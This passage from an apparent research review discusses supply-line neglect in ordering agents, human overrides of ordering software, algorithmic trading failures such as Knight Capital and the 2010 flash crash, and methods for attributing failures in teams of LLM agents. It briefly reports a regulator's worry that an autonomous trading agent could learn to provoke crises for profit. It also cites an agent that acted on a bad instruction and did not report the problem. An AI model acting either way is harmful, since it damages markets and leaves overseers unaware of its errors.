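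This is the exception from the derivation, where counting all goods on order is a mistake because an order has been lost. A supervisor should count goods on order but also check that they are coming.

In the arrangement most like supervising an autonomous agent, people could only give written guidance every four periods. Their average score was slightly below that of the agent alone, a gap that could be due to chance, and clearly below that of people who approved every order. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models, or a better way of turning advice into orders, might narrow or reverse this difference.

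The benefit also varied by game. Baek and colleagues estimated how much a person with both recommendations outperformed whichever did better, the same person without the agent or the agent alone. The average gain was clear in only one of the three games, but they calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people gained something, depending on the game. Each person managed one product, with no other agents responding to their orders, so the experiment can't show what the same overrides would do in a chain.

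### The wrong products, in the wrong direction

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% overall when they overrode its ordering software. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

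This makes sense if merchants know things about new products that aren't yet in the sales records. For a part that has sold for ten years, the software has plenty of sales data. But growing products may be a small part of the range. In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, described below, only 521 of 17,476 items were in the growth stage.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that planners adjusted the software's forecasts too often. In the fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that increases were much less likely to improve accuracy than decreases, which bears directly on a supervisor who wants to add stock. Planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast, which suggests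 a general optimism.

Large adjustments to forecasts helped more than small ones. A planner who makes a big change probably has a specific reason, such as a customer who has cancelled, whereas a small change is often a response to random variation. In the supermarket study, however, larger cuts to orders carried a higher risk of stockouts, so a rule of thumb from forecasting may not work for ordering.

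Goodwin and De Baets reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while decreases, particularly large ones, usually improved it.

If this carries over to ordering, a supervisor who orders extra stock during a shortage is making the kind of change people get wrong most often. But the forecasting studies can't confirm the rest of the prediction, because a forecast can be wrong even when nobody has forgotten what is on order.

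### Is it safer to change the forecast than the order?

A firm can let people change the software's forecast but not its orders. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele tested this in the spare-parts experiment, with 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. Letting merchants adjust the forecast raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the software.

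This result and the earlier loss of 5.77% suggest, but don't prove, that people should change forecasts and leave orders alone. The ordering rule may explain why. When someone raises the forecast, the software still subtracts the goods in stock and on order before calculating how much to buy. Because the software places the extra order itself, it includes that order in later calculations.

Changing the forecast prevents the worse version, in which stock peaks at 23.25, but it doesn't stop a supervisor from overreacting. In the worked example, a supervisor who raised the forecast from 8 cases to 11 in weeks 2 and 3, then put it back, would cause exactly the same orders as one who added 6 cases to the agent's order in each of those weeks, if the agent counted them. Stock would still peak at 19.5.

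The two experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested different kinds of override and neither randomly assigned merchants to change forecasts or orders in the same trial. Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast doesn't always mean a higher profit, so a firm that scored its planners only on accuracy could reward the wrong changes.

At the other extreme, a person can change the target itself. *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016) covers an electronics company where four managers made more than 4,400 changes to the order-up-to levels for about 1,800 spare parts. The managers often gave a rise or fall in demand as the reason, but when the researchers checked the sales data, they found a different trend in about a fifth of cases for the more important parts and a quarter for the others.

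Syntetos and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the changes. For the more important parts, the managers' targets reduced the money tied up in stock by 0.6% or 3.2%, depending on how the simulation calculated orders. Service got slightly worse in the version with the larger saving. For the other parts, stock rose by 1% or less and service barely changed.

The method of calculating orders mattered far more than the managers did. One method subtracts the stock on hand from the target but ignores goods still on their way, which in Sterman's terms is an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0. With the simulation's two-month delivery time, this rule is exactly at the limit where swings stop dying out. The other method orders what customers bought plus any change in the target, which amounts to counting the whole supply line.

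With the software's own targets, the version that left out goods on order held 43% more stock of the important parts than the version that counted them. Some of the extra stock improved service, with 99% of months free of shortages instead of 92%. But the difference is much larger than anything the managers achieved by adjusting targets. A supervisor should probably find out how an agent treats goods on order before reviewing its individual decisions.

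### How much freedom should a supervisor have?

Limiting the number of overrides may keep the useful ones and remove many of the rest. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decided how to restock the machines. Some workers couldn't override it, some could override it freely, and others could only reduce the quantities of up to two products per machine.

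| | Change in stock | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

With a limit, workers chose better products to override. The benefits were largest for experienced workers, for products that gave workers a strong incentive, and for products in their growth stage. That last result agrees with Kesavan and Kushwaha's finding about car parts.

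A limit might also help a supervisor who tends to add too much. If the supervisor in the derivation could add 6 cases only once, in week 2, and the agent counted them, stock would peak at 15 instead of 19.5. But Zhao and colleagues limited only reductions, and vending workers may overreact in a different direction from someone facing a backlog.

Another approach is to block only the overrides that look like mistakes. The supermarket researchers tested this on past data from two other stores, where employees had made 842 cuts. Of the 128 cuts made within a week of a stockout, 40% led to another stockout, compared with 14% of the rest. Blocking those 128 would have raised estimated profits by 1.05% and holding costs by 1.02%. The researchers judged this worthwhile because a unit's profit was about four times its holding cost.

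The policy would also have blocked 77 cuts that did no harm, some of which may have reflected real knowledge. Nobody tested it in a working store, where employees might have found a way around it. Under an equivalent rule for the derivation, supervisors would be asked what they knew that the agent didn't whenever they made an increase that took the inventory position further above its target.

### Did anyone measure the effect on suppliers?

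The field studies of overrides measured the effects on the firm that made them: its stock, stockouts, sales, profits, workload or forecast accuracy. None reported how much more the firm's suppliers' orders varied or what that cost the suppliers. Kesavan and colleagues compared products from large and small suppliers, but they measured the retailer's profit.

This leaves out much of what the beer game is about. In the derivation, the store pays $12 or $24 for its extra stock, while the supplier has to handle orders that jump to 17 and fall to 4. An override could raise a store's profit and still cost the chain money if it prevented lost sales at the store by causing larger losses upstream.

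The effect could also be the opposite. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025), some of a chain's stores received ordering recommendations. Their managers placed smaller orders, and service improved by 2.9% without extra stock. Smaller, more frequent orders would probably be easier for a supplier to handle, but the reported gains are for the stores.

Ten Hagen, in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, modelled stores and the distribution centre that supplied them, using data from a retail chain. In the model, bringing some orders forward halved the centre's capacity shortage without causing major problems in the stores. This resembles what van Donselaar's managers did, but an optimisation method chose which orders to move, taking into account the centre's workload, which a store manager usually wouldn't see.

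Syntetos and colleagues also describe their 2011 simulation, in which changes to forecasts affected a supply chain more noticeably than changes to orders. They report that Disney and colleagues (2004), using the beer game, found that human intervention made routine ordering worse but could help in exceptional situations if people had simple procedures to follow. This finding comes closest to the prediction for supervisors, and it fits the field evidence fairly well, since the successful overrides mostly involved something unusual, such as a new product or a lost order.

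### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested a person supervising several coupled ordering agents. The field studies mostly follow one person and one system, and the experiments with chains of AI agents had no supervisor. A laboratory could run such a test without much difficulty.

At first, the agents should be four simple programs that count their whole supply lines, so that any extra swings in orders come from the people. Customer demand could rise from 4 cases to 8, as in Sterman's game, with some random sequences added so that participants can't guess the pattern. The researchers would compare three arrangements: no supervisor, one supervisor at each stage who sees only that stage, and one supervisor who sees the whole chain and can change any order. In each supervised arrangement, half the participants would see the inventory position of each agent they supervise, and half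 would see only its stock.

In half the games, supervisors should also learn a fact that the agents don't know, such as that a shipment has been lost. Without such information, an override could rarely help, and the experiment would be biased against the supervisors.

Because simple programs respond the same way every time, the researchers can replay each game without the overrides and calculate what the overrides cost or saved at every stage, which no field study can do. They could also regress the size of each override on the stock and the supply line, as they would with a player's orders.

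The central prediction is wrong if supervisors order one case fewer for every extra case already on order. If they instead respond to the stock on hand and ignore what is already on order, they are making the same mistake as the game's players. Comparing chains that have four separate supervisors with chains that have one would show whether seeing the whole chain helps. However, 30 chains with a supervisor at each stage would require 120 participants and give only 30 observations, because each chain counts as one.

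The next step would be to replace the programs with language models. This would take many more games. Long and colleagues found that identical games can turn out very differently even with no person involved, so an override might appear to help or hurt by chance.

Amar plans to have student teams play the same disrupted supply-chain game as the AI agents, under the same rules, and has published the code. The students will play in place of the agents rather than supervise them, but a version that let a student see and change each agent's proposed order would use most of the same material.

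## Do trading and pricing algorithms show the same pattern?

They do, in part. In financial markets and online shops, unlike in the supply-chain experiments, people already supervise programs that react to one another. These programs have turned small causes into very large effects, and at least one firm made matters worse when it tried to fix the problem. But only some of the failures involved neglecting something already on its way.

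### Two sellers and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a biology lab tried to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Eisen reports in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

Each seller of a new copy used a program that set its price as a multiple of the other's. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported that one seller, profnath, charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen as giving bordeebook's exact multiplier as 1.270589.

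When both programs have repriced once, each price has changed by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each round multiplies the price by 1.268, so it grows without limit. Starting from the price that Eisen's lab saw, ten rounds would take bordeebook's copy to about $23,698,690. The recorded peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. Profnath then noticed and intervened.

Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Bordeebook may not have owned a copy, in which case it would have had to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down. Neither seller could have found the problem by checking that its own program followed its rule.

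The price increase would also have been hard to spot early. If the prices had started at $35.54, profnath's price would have reached about $117 after five rounds, which isn't strange for a rare book. It would have passed $1.7 million about 40 rounds later.

This resembles the chain of ordering programs that are each stable alone but unstable together. However, the prices only rose, and neither program had a supply line to neglect. The prices would have kept climbing even with no delay. A price ceiling would have stopped the climb, much as a spending cap limited the worst orders from language models.

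### Knight Capital buys the same shares again and again

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a program kept placing orders that it had already filled. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

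Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old part of its code, called Power Peg, used to count the shares bought so far and stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

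In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million shares per order. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

| At Knight | In the beer game | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| The old code ignored completed trades | A player ignores beer on order | Loose. Even a player with a supply-line weight of 0 stops ordering extra when the beer arrives. The old code ignored the deliveries too. |
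| Position limits for some trading groups left out orders still in the market | A supply-line weight of 0 | Very close, but the neglect was in the firm's risk limits, not in the program that placed the orders |
| Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers | A supervisor overrides a sound program | Close in its effect. But staff suspected their own software, whereas most players blamed customers. |

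The new code seemed a likely cause because it had just gone live. Removing it from the seven servers made the problem worse, because those servers then also ran Power Peg on incoming orders. The SEC doesn't estimate how much the removal added to the loss.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but they didn't generally read messages of that type. Senior staff did see a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the position passed it. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and its figures were delayed on busy days.

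The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would not have required anyone to diagnose the problem. This is much like measuring amplification at one stage of a supply chain. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, the check would not have needed a sensitive threshold.

Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

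Knight is better evidence about supervision than about coupled agents, because one broken program did the damage. Knight's trades moved the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume. Other firms' programs must have responded, but the SEC's order doesn't trace how.

### A program that sold more because others were trading

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a better example of programs reacting to one another. The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points within minutes, and most prices had recovered by shortly after 3 p.m.

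The Flash Crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This description comes from the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017).

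The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, partly by hand, which took more than five hours. This one took about 20 minutes, according to the summary of the joint report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but hold very little, bought many of the contracts at first. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the E-mini fell about 3%. They also traded heavily with one another. In the roughly 15 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%.

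All this reselling counted as volume, and the sell program sold faster as volume rose. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If each contract it sells leads to five trades in total, including its own sale, those 900 add 4,500 to the volume. In the next minute, the program sells 9% of 14,500, or 1,305.

If other trading stays constant, its sales level off at

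900 / (1 − 0.09 × 5) ≈ 1,640 contracts a minute

With ten trades per contract, they would level off at 9,000. With more than about 11 (1/0.09), they would keep growing, for the same reason the price of the fly book did. We can't tell from the published figures how many trades each of the program's sales actually caused, or therefore how close the market came to that point.

Of all these cases, this one comes closest to supply-line neglect in an automated agent. The joint report notes that the program sped up although its earlier orders were "arguably not yet fully absorbed by fundamental buyers", meaning investors who intended to keep the contracts. Contracts held by high-frequency traders were like beer in a shipping box, because they had left the seller but hadn't reached anyone who wanted to keep them. The program responded to the resales as if they showed that the market could absorb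 more.

The market also had very little capacity to hold contracts in transit. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, while the sale was for 75,000.

They also tested whether these traders behaved differently in the crash. They estimated, second by second, how the traders' holdings changed with prices over the three previous days and while prices were falling on 6 May. The pattern changed for slower market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. The fast programs apparently behaved as they did on ordinary days, so a supervisor looking for a malfunction in one of them might have found nothing wrong.

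The high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. A habit that is harmless on a normal day can do damage when everyone is selling, and their sales coincided with a further large fall in prices. Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim, because prices and holdings affect each other.

### Who or what caused the flash crash?

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a nervous market, and buyers who were already scarce when the large sale began. The joint report gives much the same explanation, with the sale as the trigger.

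Others disputed the role of the sale, and Kirilenko and colleagues describe the main objections. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the mutual fund company submitted only offers that waited for a buyer, which would make it a much less forceful seller. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the company's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Easley and colleagues found that trading was already abnormal in the hours before the crash, by a measure meant to detect when market makers are likely losing to better-informed traders.

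The joint report and the study by Kirilenko and colleagues agree on much, but they shouldn't count as independent findings. The report drew partly on an early version of the study, and the study's four researchers had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

US prosecutors added another suspect in 2015 when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' home. The charges included spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A large fake sell order can lead other traders, or their programs, to act as if prices are about to fall. Fortune (2016) reported that Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to give up $12.9 million in illegal profits.

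He originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. The judge gave him a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in identifying other cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Navinder Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not how far prices would have fallen without him in the 2010 flash crash. A very large sale into a market with few buyers could have caused a crash by itself, and his fake sell orders could still have made buyers scarcer. For a supervisor of trading programs, the loop in which higher volume triggers more selling, which raises volume again, needs fixing in either case because it would also enlarge the next disturbance.

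### Why did five seconds help?

At 2:45:28, the E-mini market had buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds.

The exchange had set this safeguard to pause trading when a chain of automatic sales was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise, although the sell program carried on until 2:51.

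The five-second pause interrupted the rapid reselling and was long enough for trading programs to submit new orders. But this was only one pause, and prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway.

In a supply chain, a useful pause would have to be much longer. Take the player from the earlier worked example, who ignores the supply line, waits three weeks for beer and wants 12 cases in stock. Suppose this player corrects the whole shortfall in week 1, orders only the usual 8 cases until the extra beer arrives, then corrects again in week 4. The orders are 12, 8, 8, 16 and then 8 every week. Stock reaches 12 in week 7 and stays there. The player still gives the supply line a weight of 0, but the pause prevents them from correcting the same shortfall twice.

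Waiting one full delivery time between interventions is slower than counting the supply line, which would let the player restore the stock in week 4. It might still be a useful rule for a supervisor who can't see what is on order.

A pause can also do harm if each firm decides on its own when to stop trading. As the shock spread from futures to shares, many firms' trading systems shut down automatically. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and others stopped buying.

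Each of these decisions was prudent for the firm that made it, but together they removed the buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The typhoon warning had a similar effect on the chains of language models. The loss of buyers also fits the prediction that several supervisors acting separately will do worse than one who can see the whole system.

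An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, which no single firm can do. The existing market-wide halts did not trigger on 6 May 2010, so from that June US exchanges also paused trading in an individual large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes.

### August 2007: the same trades in different funds

Trading programs can also affect one another when the funds using them hold similar shares. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered unusually large losses, although the stock market moved much less. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash, and that this lowered the value of similar portfolios at other funds, which then sold too.

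Borrowing makes such a loop much stronger. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money and borrows enough to hold $800 million of shares. If the shares fall by 3%, the fund loses $24 million and has $76 million of its investors' money left. To hold eight times that amount again, it must sell $168 million of shares, cutting its holding from $776 million to $608 million. Its sales push prices down for the next fund.

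Khandani and Lo couldn't see what the funds owned, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. The strategy lost about 6.9% over three days and regained 5.9% on the fourth. We would expect a quick rebound if forced sales had pushed prices away from their usual level, but we can't tell from the rebound who sold first.

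This resembles the beer game less than the flash crash does. It could happen without any fund forgetting its own pending orders. Each fund's sales affected the others through prices within minutes or hours, and every fund that reduced its own risk increased the risk for the rest.

### What happens when people run the robots?

Real market crashes have no control group, but Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues provided one in *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024) by letting people in a laboratory market choose whether to trade by hand or through simple programs.

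The experiment had 137 participants in 17 sessions, nearly all with eight traders. They traded a share that paid a random dividend, averaging 50 cents, after each of 15 periods and then expired. Everyone could calculate the share's value, which started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents after every period. People in this kind of market usually bid the price far above that value before it collapses.

A participant could set a robot to keep an offer to buy or sell in the market at a chosen price, or to wait for someone else's offer and take it if the price was good enough. In some sessions people could stop their robots at any time, and in others they couldn't stop them until the period ended. In a third group of sessions, they also paid a penalty if they didn't start one. Four sessions had no robots.

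The robots didn't bring prices closer to the share's true value. The researchers had expected them to, because people would have to think ahead when they set up the robots.

| | By hand only | Robots, can stop | Robots, can't stop | Robots compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Average distance from true value (cents) | 179 | 172 | 209 | 161 |
| More sudden jumps and crashes than by hand? | – | Not clearly | Not clearly | Yes |

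None of the differences in pricing was statistically significant. Sudden price movements were common in the first periods of the robot sessions, but only the sessions with compulsory robots had significantly more of them than the sessions where people traded by hand.

People's early attempts to manage their robots may have caused some of this. In one session where they could stop their robots freely, they started 35 in the first period, but only about five were running at any one time because they kept stopping robots and starting new ones. Prices jumped around as they did this. The researchers think people were trying, and failing, to guess which prices the others would use, which resembles the distrust among beer game players.

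Trades that included a manual order had about 65% lower odds of being part of a crash. This is encouraging for human involvement, but people may have placed more manual orders at calmer moments. Small manual orders that triggered a trade immediately were more common in sudden price rises.

Asparouhova and colleagues also report that people earned more when they used robots alongside their own trading. The effect was tiny, and shifting another half of their trades to robots was associated with earning 72 cents less, when average earnings were about $248 in the experiment's currency. The higher earnings could also reflect skill, since people who know when to use a robot may also be better at trading by hand.

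The result about compulsory robots needs to be replicated. It depends on comparing three sessions from 2023 with four manual sessions from 2017, and the software and instructions had changed in between.

The market's software also rejected any order that a trader couldn't pay for after allowing for their open orders. Someone with $10 and an open bid of $6 could bid at most $4 more. The software therefore counted each trader's whole supply line, which some of Knight's position limits did not. As a result, the experiment can show how people misjudge one another, but not what happens when a robot spends the same money twice.

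The evidence is mixed on whether just knowing that robots might be present changes how people trade. According to Asparouhova and colleagues, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) found that prices improved when traders knew they might face a robot, but Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found no effect.

### Markets of language models

Language models seem less prone than people to price bubbles when trading an asset whose true value they can work out. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, using some markets with copies of one model and others with a mixture of models. Prices generally stayed near the true value, with only small bubbles, and the models' strategies varied less than people's.

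The lack of variety could be a weakness in a crisis, when a market needs some traders to buy while others sell. If copies of one model all decide to sell, none of them will buy. The experiment's calm prices don't show whether this would happen, because everyone knew how to value the asset and no large seller arrived unexpectedly.

Instructions can easily change how models trade. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira told models to act as different types of investor, such as value investors, who compare the price with the asset's worth, or momentum traders, who follow recent price movements. The models kept to their assigned strategies, and the simulated markets produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead many agents to act alike. A firm that tests its own prompt in isolation wouldn't discover that its competitors use nearly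 the same one.

Neither study tests supply-line neglect directly. A researcher could test it by giving a model a large order to complete, delaying the reports of its trades, and checking whether it accounts for orders it has sent but has no report on yet.

### What do regulators worry about?

Financial authorities worry more about AI traders acting alike than about any one of them losing track of its own orders. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, listed correlated behaviour among the main risks of AI in finance. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models or data could take the same positions and sell together under stress. It also said that an autonomous trading agent might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

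In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund thought AI could make markets more efficient, but also more volatile in times of stress. It advised regulators to review trading halts and the deposits that traders must put up against losses.

These warnings are based largely on older algorithms and on reasoning about incentives. The events of August 2007 support the concern about similar positions quite well. The flash crash suggests that loops between traders with very different strategies deserve as much attention, since the mutual fund company's program and the high-frequency traders formed one. Greater variety among AI traders therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent such a loop.

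A US rule already addresses part of the Knight problem by requiring brokers to have controls that automatically block orders above preset limits and catch duplicates before they reach the market. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under this rule. But the rule applies to one broker at a time. A loop can run through several firms while each stays within its limits, so regulators also need safeguards for the whole market, such as the pause in E-mini trading.

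### Where does the comparison with the beer game break down?

Prices are the most important difference. Beer always costs the same in the game, so a glut doesn't attract new customers. In a market, a fall in price usually brings in buyers. By 3:08 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started, whereas a beer game team may need months to clear its surplus. But prices can also spread problems, as they did between the two booksellers and among the funds in 2007. They steady a market only if enough traders know roughly what something is worth and have the money to act on it.

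Traders can also cancel many of their orders. In the beer game, ordered beer always arrives eventually, but a buy order waiting in a market may be cancelled before anyone can sell to it, and spoofers place orders so that others will count them. A trading program is therefore right to discount other people's waiting orders, but it should count its own in full until it has confirmed that they are cancelled.

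Supervisors of trading programs also have much less time to act than someone supervising a beer chain, who has a week to consider each order. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review individually, and even 45 minutes wasn't long enough for the staff to find the fault. Advice to look at the whole supply line before overriding an order, though useful to a warehouse manager, is of little use to someone watching a program that has already made thousands of trades. People therefore have to exercise their judgement mostly beforehand, by choosing limits and the conditions under which a program must stop.

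Traders also don't share their costs the way the four players in the beer game do. Some of Knight's counterparties got better prices because of its mistake, and a high-frequency firm can profit on a day when other investors lose heavily. Sharing information, one of the best remedies for supply chains, therefore works less well in trading, because if a fund announces a plan to sell 75,000 contracts, others may sell first.

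## Can anyone tell which agent caused a joint failure?

The records alone are usually not enough to tell which agent caused a joint failure. When a team of language-model agents fails, the best automated methods of 2026 correctly identify the responsible agent in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, and the responsible step in between a third and just over half. Experts often disagree about the right answer. But a supervisor of AI agents can run the same episode again with one thing changed. That was impossible for the beer game's players, who mostly blamed the customers, and for the investigators who disputed the cause of the flash crash.

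### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 records of agent teams failing to answer questions that required web searches, documents or calculations. An algorithm designed most of the teams, and engineers built one, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts read the records and named one agent and one step as responsible for each failure, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until all three agreed.

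The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. The best method for identifying agents gave GPT-4o the whole record at once and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for identifying steps showed it the record one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 12% or so expected from random guessing. However, all three methods they tried correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents was most often at fault. That may be enough for a supervisor deciding which agent to inspect first.

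Newer methods trace how an error spreads. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the failure to find up to four suspect steps, then asks a model which correction would have made the task succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at each handoff whether the agent made proper use of what it received. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Who&When if the method isn't given the answer to the team's original question.

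| | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, other teams | Step, other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Best result in each column from Zhang and colleagues | 53% | 9% | 51% | 17% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |

Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, and the best found only 12% of the faulty steps in Magentic-One's records. Yet one of the five, Qwen3.8-Max, found 72% in a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of that dataset put an error into a run that had succeeded and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. The datasets differ in other ways too, but finding a planted error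 is probably much easier than explaining a failure that several agents produced together.

Better records also help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that one method identified 17% of the responsible steps when given only what the agents had written, and 30% when also given their inputs and settings. In an ordering chain, this means saving each agent's stock, supply line and incoming order along with the order it placed.

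### Do the experts agree?

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers that don't match the label. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 records. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, while 56.1% had a single vote.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and judged 14 of them uncertain. GPT-5 matched 53% of the other labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In one record, naming either agent alone would be misleading, because the agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

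Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures from 1,642 records into 14 types. According to *ToMAS* (2026), they traced most failures to the teams' specifications and coordination rather than to weak models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same types and classifies 32.3% of failures as misalignment between agents. But that figure includes the 13.2% of failures in which an agent's action contradicted its own stated reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. Excluding these leaves 19.1% as misalignment between agents.

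Even a perfect count of agents' mistakes would miss some joint failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that components can interact to cause an accident even when each one works as designed.

### The earliest step that would have fixed it

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. This method works well when one agent misreads a date and the others copy the error, but poorly when four agents share the same habit.

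Suppose all four agents in an ordering chain behave like Sterman's average player, and customers' purchases rise and fall by 3 cases over a 21-week cycle. Each agent enlarges the swing by 18%, as in the earlier example, so the factory's orders rise and fall by 3 × 1.18⁴, or 5.8 cases. An agent that counted its whole supply line would instead shrink the swing by 29%.

| Agents that count their whole supply line | Swing in the factory's orders |
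|---|---|
| None | 5.8 cases |
| Any one | 3.5 cases |
| Any two | 2.1 cases |

(This assumes that no order falls to zero and no supplier runs out.)

It doesn't matter which agents change, because their effects multiply. If failure means that the factory's orders swing more than customers' purchases do, correcting one agent wouldn't prevent it, so no agent is responsible under the definition. If failure means a swing of more than 4 cases, correcting any one of the four agents would prevent it, so the agent that went wrong first is responsible under the definition. This would be the retailer, because changes in demand reach it first, although it orders by the same rule as the others.

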